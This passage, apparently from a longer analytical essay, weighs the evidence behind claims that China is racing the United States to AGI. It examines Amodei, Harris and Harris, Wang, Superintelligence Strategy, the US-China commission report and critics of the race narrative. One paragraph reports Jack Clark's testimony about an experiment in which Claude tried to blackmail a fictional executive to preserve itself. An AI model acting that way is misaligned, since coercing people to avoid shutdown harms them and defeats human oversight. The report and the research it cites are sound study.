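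Amodei's DeepSeek essay discusses China at greater length, mostly in relation to chips. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. He thought the leak of chips so far did not show that export controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and he argued that $1 billion of trade is much easier to hide than $10 billion or $100 billion.

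Amodei argues that if both countries had these systems, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its industrial base might take a commanding lead in everything. That argument is about China's capabilities, and he addresses how China would use them only at the end, where he cites its human rights violations and its aggressive behavior on the world stage. The aggressive behavior is better evidence than most in this literature, since it at least concerns foreign policy. It supports a forecast of more pressure on China's neighbors but not one of global dominance, and Amodei does not claim otherwise. In a footnote he says that he wants to keep military dominance from China, not medicine or a higher standard of living.

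He gave a further reason in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Besides doubting that authoritarian countries would use powerful AI well, he said that if America is not ahead, "there's this racing dynamic." He was discussing American safety laws, and his worry was that any lab that slowed down would lose its place. This reason has nothing to do with the Party's character, since a close race with a democracy such as France would raise the same problem.

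In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Congress about an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail a fictional executive to preserve itself. He said that models from every major lab behaved similarly when tested, and concluded, "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China" (Clark, 2025). He is right in the sense that Congress cannot regulate a laboratory in Hangzhou. But this is a reason for alarm only if we assume that nobody in China will manage the risk either, and the blackmail experiment is no evidence for that.

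Amodei's description had shifted by January 2026, when *The Adolescence of Technology* ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. The Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then other non-democratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies, by implication including his own. Amodei ranks the Party first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He denies any animus toward China and expects the Chinese people to suffer most. His evidence is the Party's use of AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, and its suspected use of TikTok for propaganda.

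His evidence supports this claim better than it supported the one he made a year earlier. He writes that China might use AI to conquer other countries, but his case no longer depends on Beijing having designs on the rest of the world. He argues that even if several powers balanced one another, each could still permanently repress its own population, and that this would be terrible enough to be worth preventing.

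The same change makes the position more threatening to Beijing. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also raises a stronger version of his view, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this would have good reason to build powerful AI quickly, just to stay in office. An observer in Washington might then take the leader's haste as proof that he had wanted dominance all along.

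Amodei has continued to argue for denying China chips. He said selling them to China on the theory that it spreads American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, but stopped short of a blanket ban. Altman was trying to take both sides in the same debate.

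### Are all the labs "CCP-penetrated"?

The company leaders mostly predict what Beijing would do with powerful AI. Harris and Harris believe it has already infiltrated the leading AI labs: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." They add in a footnote that other powers have probably done the same.

"Penetrated" could mean that one homesick engineer talks to a consulate, or that a hacker can copy a finished model at will. It also takes much more evidence to show that almost certainly all the leading labs have been penetrated than to show that very probably some have, even though their risks are linked. If there were five leading labs, each with a 95 percent chance of having been penetrated, and the risks were independent, the chance that all five had been penetrated would be about 77 percent. The true figure would be higher because the same Chinese agencies would be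 attacking similar defenses.

A reader can check the public cases that Harris and Harris list in a footnote:

- Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI disclosed this itself in October 2024 and said that its defenses had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes.
- A Google engineer stole AI secrets. This is Linwei Ding, whose theft convictions stand and whose espionage convictions do not.
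- Hackers backed by the Chinese state got hold of a Microsoft key that opened customers' data in the cloud. This was a real state operation, and a serious one, but its target was not an AI lab.
- Chinese hackers broke into major American broadband companies.

These cases establish that Chinese agencies are capable and active, and that at least one of them was interested in OpenAI. None of them shows that the Party has penetrated a leading lab. For that, Harris and Harris rely on unnamed lab insiders, who told them that "nation-state actors" were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If this is true, it matters more than everything in the footnote. But as Harris and Harris report it, the insiders do not say which nation was responsible, and we cannot tell whether they saw the thefts or only heard about them.

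The testimony from the other interviews is more tentative than the executive summary, which says "almost certainly." One researcher repeated a joke among colleagues that they really worked for China's top lab, since "probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on." A former OpenAI researcher said that executives know the Party has "probably" penetrated them, but added that he was guessing at what they think. A former official at the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, spoke of how compromised one lab "might be."

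In fairness, people rarely speak on the record about counterintelligence, and some of these sources could have lost their jobs by doing so. Harris and Harris also redacted material that may bear on the question. It would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had nobody in any leading American lab. A reader without access to the sources can reasonably believe that much, but the stronger claim is best read as the judgment of two well-connected people.

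Their reasoning is less careful elsewhere. They expect China to divert data center parts, such as transformers and generators, from American buyers to its own projects, and they say that lengthening delivery times "will be a sign" of this. They add that if the Chinese are clever, they will never announce the policy, and Americans will blame the delays on high demand. But demand is in fact high and would lengthen delivery times whether or not Beijing had given an order, so longer delivery times alone are not evidence of diversion.

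National security professionals also told Harris and Harris how the race might end. As an American lab nears superintelligence, Chinese agents steal what they need, sabotage the lab so that it falls behind, and hand the work to Chinese companies to finish. This could happen only if Beijing already understood the value of superintelligence. Ten months earlier, Aschenbrenner, whom the report cites with approval, thought that it did not. Harris and Harris propose much the same tactic for the United States, recommending that an American project include offensive operations to disrupt similar projects by adversaries.

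### Wang's letter and *Superintelligence Strategy*

Wang's letter has the most warlike title of these texts but makes the mildest claims about Beijing. Scale AI published it the day after President Trump's inauguration, and Wang told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that he had acted because the new White House was inviting ideas from industry. In the letter, he writes of an "AI war" and an arms race. He says that the Chinese government is investing at an unprecedented pace, that Chinese models are no longer a year behind, and that Beijing spends about ten times as much as the American government on "AI implementation and adoption." He says nothing about AGI, Chinese attitudes to safety or whether Beijing keeps its word.

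His five proposals concern government spending, the workforce, federal data, energy and regulation. He complains, for example, that leading technology companies put about 30 percent of their AI investment into data, which Scale sells, while the government puts roughly 90 percent of its own into algorithms and neglects the rest. Almost all of this advice would be equally good or bad if the country catching up were Japan. The letter describes a competition to spread the use of AI, though its headline calls it a war.

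In his April testimony, Wang did attribute an aim to Beijing, and this time he gave footnotes. He told the committee that Xi declared plans in 2018 to "dominate AI by 2030." His footnote cites a translation of the plan that the State Council issued in 2017, which sets the goal of leading the world. Wang also said that the Chinese army had issued 81 contracts to language model companies in the first half of 2024, but the headline of the *South China Morning Post* article he cites is about the public sector in general. He reported a Bank of China investment of 1.4 trillion yuan, while the headline of his source gives 1 trillion. These errors are fairly small, but the first two make Beijing sound more threatening and the third makes it sound richer.

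*Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out six weeks after the letter, describes Beijing differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against an American crash program to build superintelligence, which people were by then calling a Manhattan Project. They say such a program would be too large to hide, and that China would not wait for it to finish. China would be at America's mercy if the program worked, and in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of what they had built. Beijing would therefore have reason to stop the project, at first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking the data centers.

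"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper still recommends that the United States compete by making more of its own chips and using AI in the military, and it argues that both governments would prefer to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists.

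The argument requires Beijing to be frightened, well informed and rational, but not wicked. It would apply equally to an American government watching a Chinese project, and is meant to. It is based on what any great power would do and on an analogy with nuclear strategy, without evidence that Chinese officials think in these terms.

Wang can consistently hold both positions, since a country can adopt AI faster than its rival without trying to build a machine that would overpower that rival. But people who saw only his full-page advertisement, with its message that America must win the AI war, would not have guessed that he would soon put his name to a warning that too complete a victory could get the data centers bombed.

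These writers disagree most sharply about what Beijing would do if it saw that it was losing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage, and conclude that the United States should not sprint for a monopoly. Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, but conclude that the United States should harden its labs and disrupt Chinese projects in turn. Amodei hopes that Beijing will eventually take the bargain. The export controls of October 2022 offer a small test, since they were a deliberate attempt to make China fall behind. So far as the public record shows, Beijing neither surrendered nor turned to sabotage, but responded mainly by spending more on its own chip industry. It might respond differently to being a few months from someone else's superintelligence, which is much more frightening than a chip shortage.

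## What the US-China commission told Congress

Unlike a chief executive who argues for a race, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a legal duty "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what trade with China means for American security. It also has a professional staff. For the 2024 report, the commissioners held six public hearings, took testimony from 59 expert witnesses, and traveled to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. They cite their sources, with more than 600 notes in the technology chapter alone, so readers can check the evidence for each claim about Beijing's aims.

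The report contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners chose ten as the most important and listed the AGI program, with its multiyear contracts and top priority rating, first. The recommendation does not mention China or any other competitor in the race, and it includes no budget or deadline. When Axios asked how the program would work, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch."

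### From the atomic bomb to chip funds

The reasons would most likely be in chapter 3, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. About 26 of the chapter's 67 pages of text are on AI.

The commissioners begin with the national program that built China's atomic bomb. They connect it to state research programs from 1986 and 1997 and to a 2006 plan for homegrown innovation. Made in China 2025, an industrial policy for ten sectors, followed in 2015. They argue that under Xi the Party has tightened its control over research and directed even more resources to technologies it considers decisive.

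China spends heavily on research and development, but estimates of the state's share vary. Adjusted for price differences, China spent $668 billion in 2021, against $806 billion in the United States. Official figures put the government's share at about a fifth in both countries. But the research firm Rhodium Group also counted tax breaks and off-budget financing, and estimated that about 60 percent of the financing in Chinese science and technology came from government-related sources. State-led investment in chips alone has exceeded $150 billion since 2014, by one estimate made before a new national fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024.

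The commissioners write that Beijing wants AI for its armed forces as well as for economic growth. Their best figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET examined almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded between April and November 2020, and found 119 that were directly related to AI. Of those, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, 16 percent for maintenance and logistics, and only 4 percent for command and control. The commissioners warn that these data are old and incomplete. They also report CSET's finding that the American military was buying AI for much the same purposes. The contracts are therefore good evidence that the PLA is modernizing, but not that its ambitions are unusual.

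In a more troubling example, according to Microsoft, a group linked to the Party used AI-generated content to interfere in Taiwan's elections in January 2024. On election day the group posted audio, probably AI-generated, in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate, though he had endorsed nobody. Microsoft called the campaign the first use of AI to influence a foreign election.

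The commissioners conclude that if China gets ahead in these technologies, American industries could come to depend on China and the military balance could shift toward the PLA. Their case on industrial dependence is persuasive, because a government that can cut off its customers has power over them, whatever its aim in building the factories. Chinese firms already make 77 percent of the world's battery cathodes and 92 percent of its anodes, and the commissioners fear that a flood of cheap, older chips will come next.

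### Fear, mixed success and scattered chips

The commissioners also attribute defensive motives to Beijing. They write that Chinese techno-nationalism is often "rooted in fear of being dominated by technologically superior foreign powers." Chinese leaders talk constantly about "chokepoint" technologies, which are imports that a hostile country could withhold. In 2018 a state newspaper published a list of 35 of them. According to the commissioners, Beijing sees American policy as containment and wants to be ready for a possible war over Taiwan.

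A government that fears losing its supply of chips will pay to make its own, and so will one that wants to dominate the chip industry. We can therefore infer little about the government's motive from the $150 billion.

The commissioners say that China is having "mixed success" in AI. When they wrote, the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. One study put Chinese chipmakers about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced processors. Three American companies had 67 percent of the world's cloud market, and the three largest Chinese ones had about 8 percent. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies trailed by at least two years, although by June some analysts thought that two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4. CSET researchers found that most of the state's guidance funds, which mix public and private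 capital, "fail to live up to their ambitions."

Some of the Chinese weaknesses that the commissioners list are also evidence of China's priorities. Before a company may release a chatbot, it must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the model gives "safe" answers. It must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The commissioners think such rules may hold back China's models. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead of months could decide everything would probably not take that risk. In 2023 and 2024, Beijing evidently cared more about controlling what chatbots said than about developing them quickly.

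Beijing had not gathered its scarce chips in one place either. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and a month later the head of Baidu complained that there were "too many" and that this seriously wasted computing power. The chapter's closest example of concentration is a national network that pools data center capacity, but the network is meant to let more people use the data centers. At least 16 local governments were also giving companies vouchers to rent advanced chips cheaply. This is a sensible policy for getting AI into factories and offices, and it is close to the opposite of how the Manhattan Project handled uranium.

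The PLA is cautious about AI. The commissioners note that the Party tightly controls military decisions, and they quote a scholar at a Singapore institute who expects Xi's preferences to outweigh whatever a machine recommends. Nothing in these pages of the commission's report suggests that Chinese officials want a superintelligence, though they could hesitate to let software advise a general and still want one.

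### The notes behind the strongest sentences

Most of the boldest claims about Beijing's aims come early in the chapter, before the pages on AI. The table lists the main ones, with two from the AI pages and one from the executive summary.

| What the commissioners write | What they cite | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing hopes to become powerful, self-sufficient and "impervious" to containment | A 2023 state news report on remarks by Xi; a 2022 article by Xi | Chinese documents |
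| China "is seeking to dominate emerging technology industries" | No note | None |
| Xi backs technologies that can bring "dominance this century by leapfrogging the United States" | No note | None |
| Xi wants to seize the "high ground" of innovation | Five Party and state texts | Chinese documents |
| China wants growth and leverage abroad "through dominance in key technologies of the future" | A Brookings paper; a 2024 opinion from eight Chinese government departments | One of each |
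| China "hopes to eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power" | The same Brookings paper; a 2020 essay by two Americans | Western analysts |
| China's investment in AI serves efforts to "leapfrog" the United States militarily | CSET researchers | Western analysts |
| The PLA has long tried to leapfrog the United States and "shift the global balance of power" | Two American researchers | Western analysts |
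| China pursues a "goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power" | No note; the summary has none | None |

The commissioners can point to Xi's own words for their claim that Beijing wants self-reliance and a leading place in innovation, but they cite only Western analysts or no one when they say it wants to overtake or displace the United States. The claim about leverage through key technologies is a partial exception, because one of its two sources is an official plan for "future industries."

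A citation of a Western analyst is still some evidence. CSET's researchers read Chinese procurement records, so the sources cited for the military claims may well draw on Chinese texts. But the commissioners had a budget, translators and plenty of space, and they readily quote Chinese officials on data, robots and cloud computing, so it is strange that they quote none on the most serious charge.

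The "eclipse" sentence describes what China hopes to achieve by promoting "new quality productive forces," Xi's slogan for growth through advanced technology, which the National People's Congress made its top policy priority in March 2024. One of the sentence's two sources is a May 2020 essay, "China Has Two Paths To Global Domination," by Jake Sullivan and Hal Brands. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser by the time the commissioners cited it. An essay from 2020 cannot show the purpose of a 2024 campaign. The other source, a June 2024 Brookings paper by the economist Arthur Kroeber, could show it, although the paper's subtitle is "China's Strategy for Technology-Led Growth."

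The "leapfrogging" sentence is a claim about what Xi personally believes, and it has no source. The nearest note comes one sentence later and concerns Made in China 2025. The targets that follow are for shares of China's home market: 80 percent for electric vehicles and batteries, 70 percent for industrial robots and 40 percent for mobile phone chips. Foreign carmakers have good reason to dislike such targets, but holding those shares of the home market is far from dominance over the United States.

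The word "dominance" is part of the trouble, because the commissioners use it for things as different as battery sales and world power. They also write that Nvidia and AMD "dominate the design of advanced chips," and no reader would take this as a statement about what Washington plans to do to other countries. But a sentence that starts with China's share of the battery market can easily leave an impression about China's ambitions for world power.

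The executive summary describes some conduct relevant to the claim that Beijing wants to displace the United States. China has supplied goods that Russia uses in its war on Ukraine, it has used violence against Philippine ships near a disputed shoal, and its purchases of Iranian oil equal about 90 percent of Iran's government budget. Beijing's aims still have to be inferred from this conduct, but because it is foreign policy, it is more useful evidence than Aschenbrenner's list of crimes at home. It supports the belief that Beijing wants to weaken American influence and control the waters around China. The commissioners say that the pressure in the Pacific is meant to assert China's authority "across the region." The evidence does not show that Beijing wants to lead the world, and none of it concerns AI.

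The most direct official statement on military AI that the commission quotes is a position paper China submitted to the United Nations in December 2021. China called on all countries not to use AI to "seek absolute military advantage" or "pursue hegemony," but made an exception for "legitimate national defense capabilities." The commissioners observe that this exception could cover AI weapons in an invasion of Taiwan. They are right to be suspicious, since Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and gives up nothing by making such declarations. Even on their reading, the paper points only to a war over Taiwan.

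### "China is racing towards AGI"

When Jacob Helberg made this remark, he was both a commissioner and a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military. Martina and Tong (2024) also quote his reason for concern, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power." That is a reason to care whether China is racing, but it isn't evidence that China is doing so. Helberg may have given evidence that the reporters cut, since an ellipsis directly follows the word "AGI" in both their story and ThePrint's copy of it.

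Chapter 3 of the commission's report uses the term AGI only in the recommendation on page 171, which defines it and sets the goal of American leadership in it. The executive summary repeats the recommendation on page 10. The chapter's 26 pages on AI do not use the term or mention superintelligence. This is the commissioners' first recommendation, and it has no comparable discussion to support it, although the chapter supports other recommendations with a good deal of analysis. For example, the commissioners recommend restricting or banning imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and they spend about two pages on such robots, citing a Chinese ministry's targets and articles by Chinese military writers.

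This agrees with Garrison Lovely, who searched the whole report for his article in Obsolete and concluded that it contains "no evidence" for Helberg's remark. He says the report has 344 endnotes, but chapter 3 alone has 626. The numbering restarts with each chapter, so he may have taken the last number from a different one. The mistake doesn't affect his main finding, which depends on a word search.

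Lovely also lists technical mistakes, at least three of which are in the chapter. The commissioners refer to a model called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, describe OpenAI as "a closed model" when it is a company, and write that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text." Lovely takes these as signs that they didn't understand the subject well enough. He may be right about their grasp of how AI works, and that should worry anyone asked to spend billions on their definition of AGI. But they could make these mistakes and still be right about the Chinese government, so the mistakes are weak evidence about whether Helberg's claim is true.

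A search for one word can also miss evidence expressed in other words. The section most likely to contain such evidence is headed "China Seeks to Create Advanced Generative AI Models to Outcompete the United States." "China" here refers to companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, which were making "a concerted effort" to match American models. Engineers told *The New York Times* that these companies were at least a year behind, and the newspaper reported that they built almost entirely on American systems.

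Helberg could reply that anyone who builds ever better general models is heading for AGI, whether or not they use the word. Kuiken made a similar point to Axios, saying "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed." By that definition, China was racing towards AGI in 2024, and so were Meta and a number of startups in Paris and San Francisco. This use of the phrase is defensible, but it doesn't show what the Party wants, and most readers would not understand the phrase that way from a government commissioner who had just called for a new Manhattan Project.

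Lovely asks why solid evidence, if it existed, did not make it into the report. It could be in the classified annex, but Kuiken's account makes that unlikely. He would hardly have needed to warn the other commissioners against waiting for the intelligence agencies if the agencies had already briefed them on a Chinese AGI program.

### The commissioners' defense

Kuiken recalled this warning in early 2025, when Axios asked him and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, whether DeepSeek had made the matter more urgent. His advice to expect a Chinese surprise at any time comes close to assuming that China's best work is hidden. He offered it as a rule for acting under uncertainty and it should be judged as one, but it is not evidence about China.

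DeepSeek vindicates the commission less than it first appears to. Chapter 3 does not mention the company, whose R1 model startled Washington two months after the report came out. But DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had been releasing models openly since 2023, and it published R1 for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The commissioners' staff could have guarded against this surprise by reading what Chinese laboratories publish. R1 showed that a Chinese company could do more than Americans had supposed, but it did not show what the Party meant to do with the result.

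Kuiken's rule also has no stopping point. Scientists urged President Roosevelt to start the original Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany might get the bomb first. They had little evidence, and given what was at stake they were right not to wait for more. By the end of 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. In a comment that Lovely reprints in Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that once it was clear there was no German rival, the project's leaders should have asked what they were racing for. Under Kuiken's rule, they would have had no occasion to ask, because they could always have assumed that the real German project was still hidden. The commissioners name no finding about China that would lead them to call off their own program.

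Chinese officials can follow the same rule, and they would have better grounds than Kuiken had, because an official American body had publicly called for a crash program and nobody in Beijing had.

The commissioners' better argument does not depend on hidden Chinese work. Asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Many people would agree, whatever they believe about the Party's plans. This is a reason for the United States to get AGI first, but how fast it must move to do so depends on how fast China is moving. Gwern remarks that it is "easy to win a race when only one side is racing." Schriver told Axios he would worry about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead," but the commissioners had not shown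 that China was surging toward AGI.

### The 2025 report and after

At the time of the interview, the commissioners were about to hold a hearing called "Made in China 2025: Who Is Winning?" It is the first of six hearings listed in the commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2025), published that November. The question in the title is about industrial policy, and the hearing looked back at a plan that was then ten years old.

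The USCC's web page *Annual Reports* lists the new report's subjects, which include China's manufacturing and "innovation engine," its electrification, and its use of supply chains as a weapon. The commissioners had not softened their view of Beijing. They write of its "revisionist ambitions" alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea, and of its "ambitions to dominate space." But neither AI nor AGI is on the list, though AGI had been first among the commission's recommendations a year earlier. The chapter on Chinese innovation almost certainly covers AI, so the omission shows a change of emphasis but doesn't prove a change of mind. In March 2026 the commission's staff returned to AI with a paper on China's open models and industrial data. Those subjects belong to the contest over diffusion, in which a country can do very well without building AGI.

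## The critics' case that the race is largely a Western story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the only competitors in the race to AGI are American. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that American companies are racing one another, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification." They accept that China and the United States are rivals in AI and will remain so, but deny that China's leaders have made AGI a national goal or that most of the experts advising those leaders think it is near.

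The argument depends on what counts as racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) strictly defines a country as racing to AGI if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there before anyone else. Wanting better AI than other countries is not enough, and there must also be something to win, which is why nobody talks of a GDP race. For AGI the prize is decisive advantage, which some critics doubt exists. An essay in Lawfare objects that military AI has no finish line, only a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities that rivals soon copy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition is real but questions whether the winner would gain a permanent advantage.

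In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that became a book chapter in 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the strong version of the race story, in which AI speeds up AI research until no one can catch the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will reach such a point, so the fiction in his title is about China, not the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

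Weaker versions of the race story do circulate in China. Beijing's 2017 AI plan is one example, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the arms-race framing as an argument against regulation in both countries. A guest in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said there are people on both sides who "absolutely see this as a race." So the critics' claim holds only for the winner-takes-all version, and only for public statements, since a Chinese official who believed that version would have good reasons not to publish it.

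Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that, when they wrote, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models for anyone to download. The free releases are quite strong evidence that Beijing does not expect its best model to overpower its rivals, because it would hardly let them have a copy if it did. But openness also suits a country that is behind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention the goodwill China earns and the foreign projects that build on its models, and Beijing could enjoy both until it had a model it wanted to keep to itself.

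Rendall and colleagues apply the same test to Washington. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government bent on winning at any cost would not have done. On the strict definition, it is hard to say that either government has raced consistently.

### Who promoted the story, and for what

Critics who say China is not racing have to explain why so many Americans believe it is. *When the Chips Are Down*, a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim released in April 2026, attempts to explain this. It traces how technology companies and their allies used the race story from 2017 to 2025. Transformer's guide to the race texts, a companion piece by one of the four, draws on advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and government contracts.

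In the early years, companies used China as an argument against regulation and for selling to the Pentagon. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2016, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale AI got a $249 million deal in 2022.

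Under President Biden, the story shifted to AGI, and its most influential promoters were no longer mainly contractors. They included Schmidt's organizations, Anthropic, and two research institutes, CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials with ties to CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic.

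After January 2025, advocates used the same story to argue for nearly the opposite policy. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

Opponents of AI regulation have invoked China throughout the period. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said America would lose to China without the ban, which never became law. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television advertisements on the same theme. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started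 a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China overtake America in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

### What a motive can prove

The study's evidence on interests explains why the race story spread so well. It cannot show that the story is false, because people can benefit from making a claim that is true. Transformer's article uses this evidence but also compares the story with Chinese plans and spending.

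A speaker's interests matter most when a claim rests only on the speaker's word. OpenAI tells the White House that the Party is determined to overtake America, but it gives no source and asks for looser copyright rules in the same document, so readers have reason to discount the claim. Interests matter less for Aschenbrenner's claim that China builds power plants faster than the United States, because anyone can look up the figures.

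Aschenbrenner's fund shows the limits of the argument from interests. Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. He now gains if governments and companies build what he recommended. But the essay came first, and he probably believes a forecast he has bet on. The fund also bets on the technology, and a data center earns the same rent whatever Xi Jinping's aims are, so the fund is almost no evidence of why Aschenbrenner wrote what he did about the Party.

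Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Matheny was not selling chips. Wang put his name to a paper opposing a crash program for superintelligence, although Scale AI would have been an obvious supplier. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because its support for chip controls angered Nvidia but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia and Anthropic cited the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies, so a company's interests seem to predict what it asks for better than its belief in the race does.

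The critics have funders and commitments too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the center where the article's author works, as the article discloses. The foundation has therefore funded some of the people who built the case for chip controls and some who now criticize it. Hashim, one of the study's four authors, edits Transformer. Abiri teaches at a law school of Peking University. Ó hÉigeartaigh has long warned against this kind of language. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) feared that it would encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. They also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its ambitions. These ties and commitments do not show that the critics are wrong, just as Palantir's contracts do not show that Karp is wrong.

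### Calling it a matter of survival

Scholars of international relations call it securitization when a speaker persuades an audience that an issue threatens the nation's survival, and the audience then allows measures it would reject in ordinary politics. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks think that securitization largely accounts for the "cold war" view of AI.

In his essay, Aschenbrenner says the free world's survival is at stake and asks for secrecy, guarded laboratories and a partnership with the military. His critics object that once people accept the emergency, they stop examining the alternatives, and anyone who proposes one looks disloyal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head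 of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Rendall and colleagues find two gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. He also says little about what an American monopoly would do to America, even though his warning about rulers with robot armies applies to the United States as well as China.

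A speaker who securitizes an issue may still be right, as Churchill was about German rearmament in the 1930s. Many critics of the race also securitize AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that misaligned superintelligence could end in human extinction, which is as large a claim about survival as any in Situational Awareness. The critique is a good reason to ask what Aschenbrenner's emergency would permit and who could end it, but whether there is an emergency depends on other evidence.

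### The missile gap

The precedent critics cite most often is the missile gap, a false alarm about the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles, of which it turned out to have four. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and satellite photographs disproved it in 1961.

The two cases do resemble each other in some ways. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army or the Navy did. Rendall and colleagues see the technology industry's lobbying as part of the same tradition, in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerate a foreign threat. Correcting the error did not undo its effects. Kennedy's government knew by late 1961 that the gap favored the United States, but it still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles.

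But the missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviets had. They did want intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The dispute over AGI is mainly about what Beijing wants, which satellite photographs can't show. The advocates' position is weaker than the Air Force's was in one respect, because they have no comparable boast about superintelligence to quote.

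In another respect, the claim of an AI race is stronger than the missile-gap claim, because Chinese models are close to American ones, while Soviet missile forces were far behind in 1960. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, reports that the performance gap shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If Beijing did decide to race, it would start much closer to the United States than the Soviet Union did with its four missiles. The Americans of 1961 also had time to correct an overestimate or an underestimate, because missiles take years to build. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months might be decisive, discovering an error late would not help.

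By about 1970 the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Advocates can argue that the threat was real but the warnings came early, while critics can argue that the American buildup and the Soviet humiliation over Cuba in 1962 helped create the threat.

### A race that creates its own competitor

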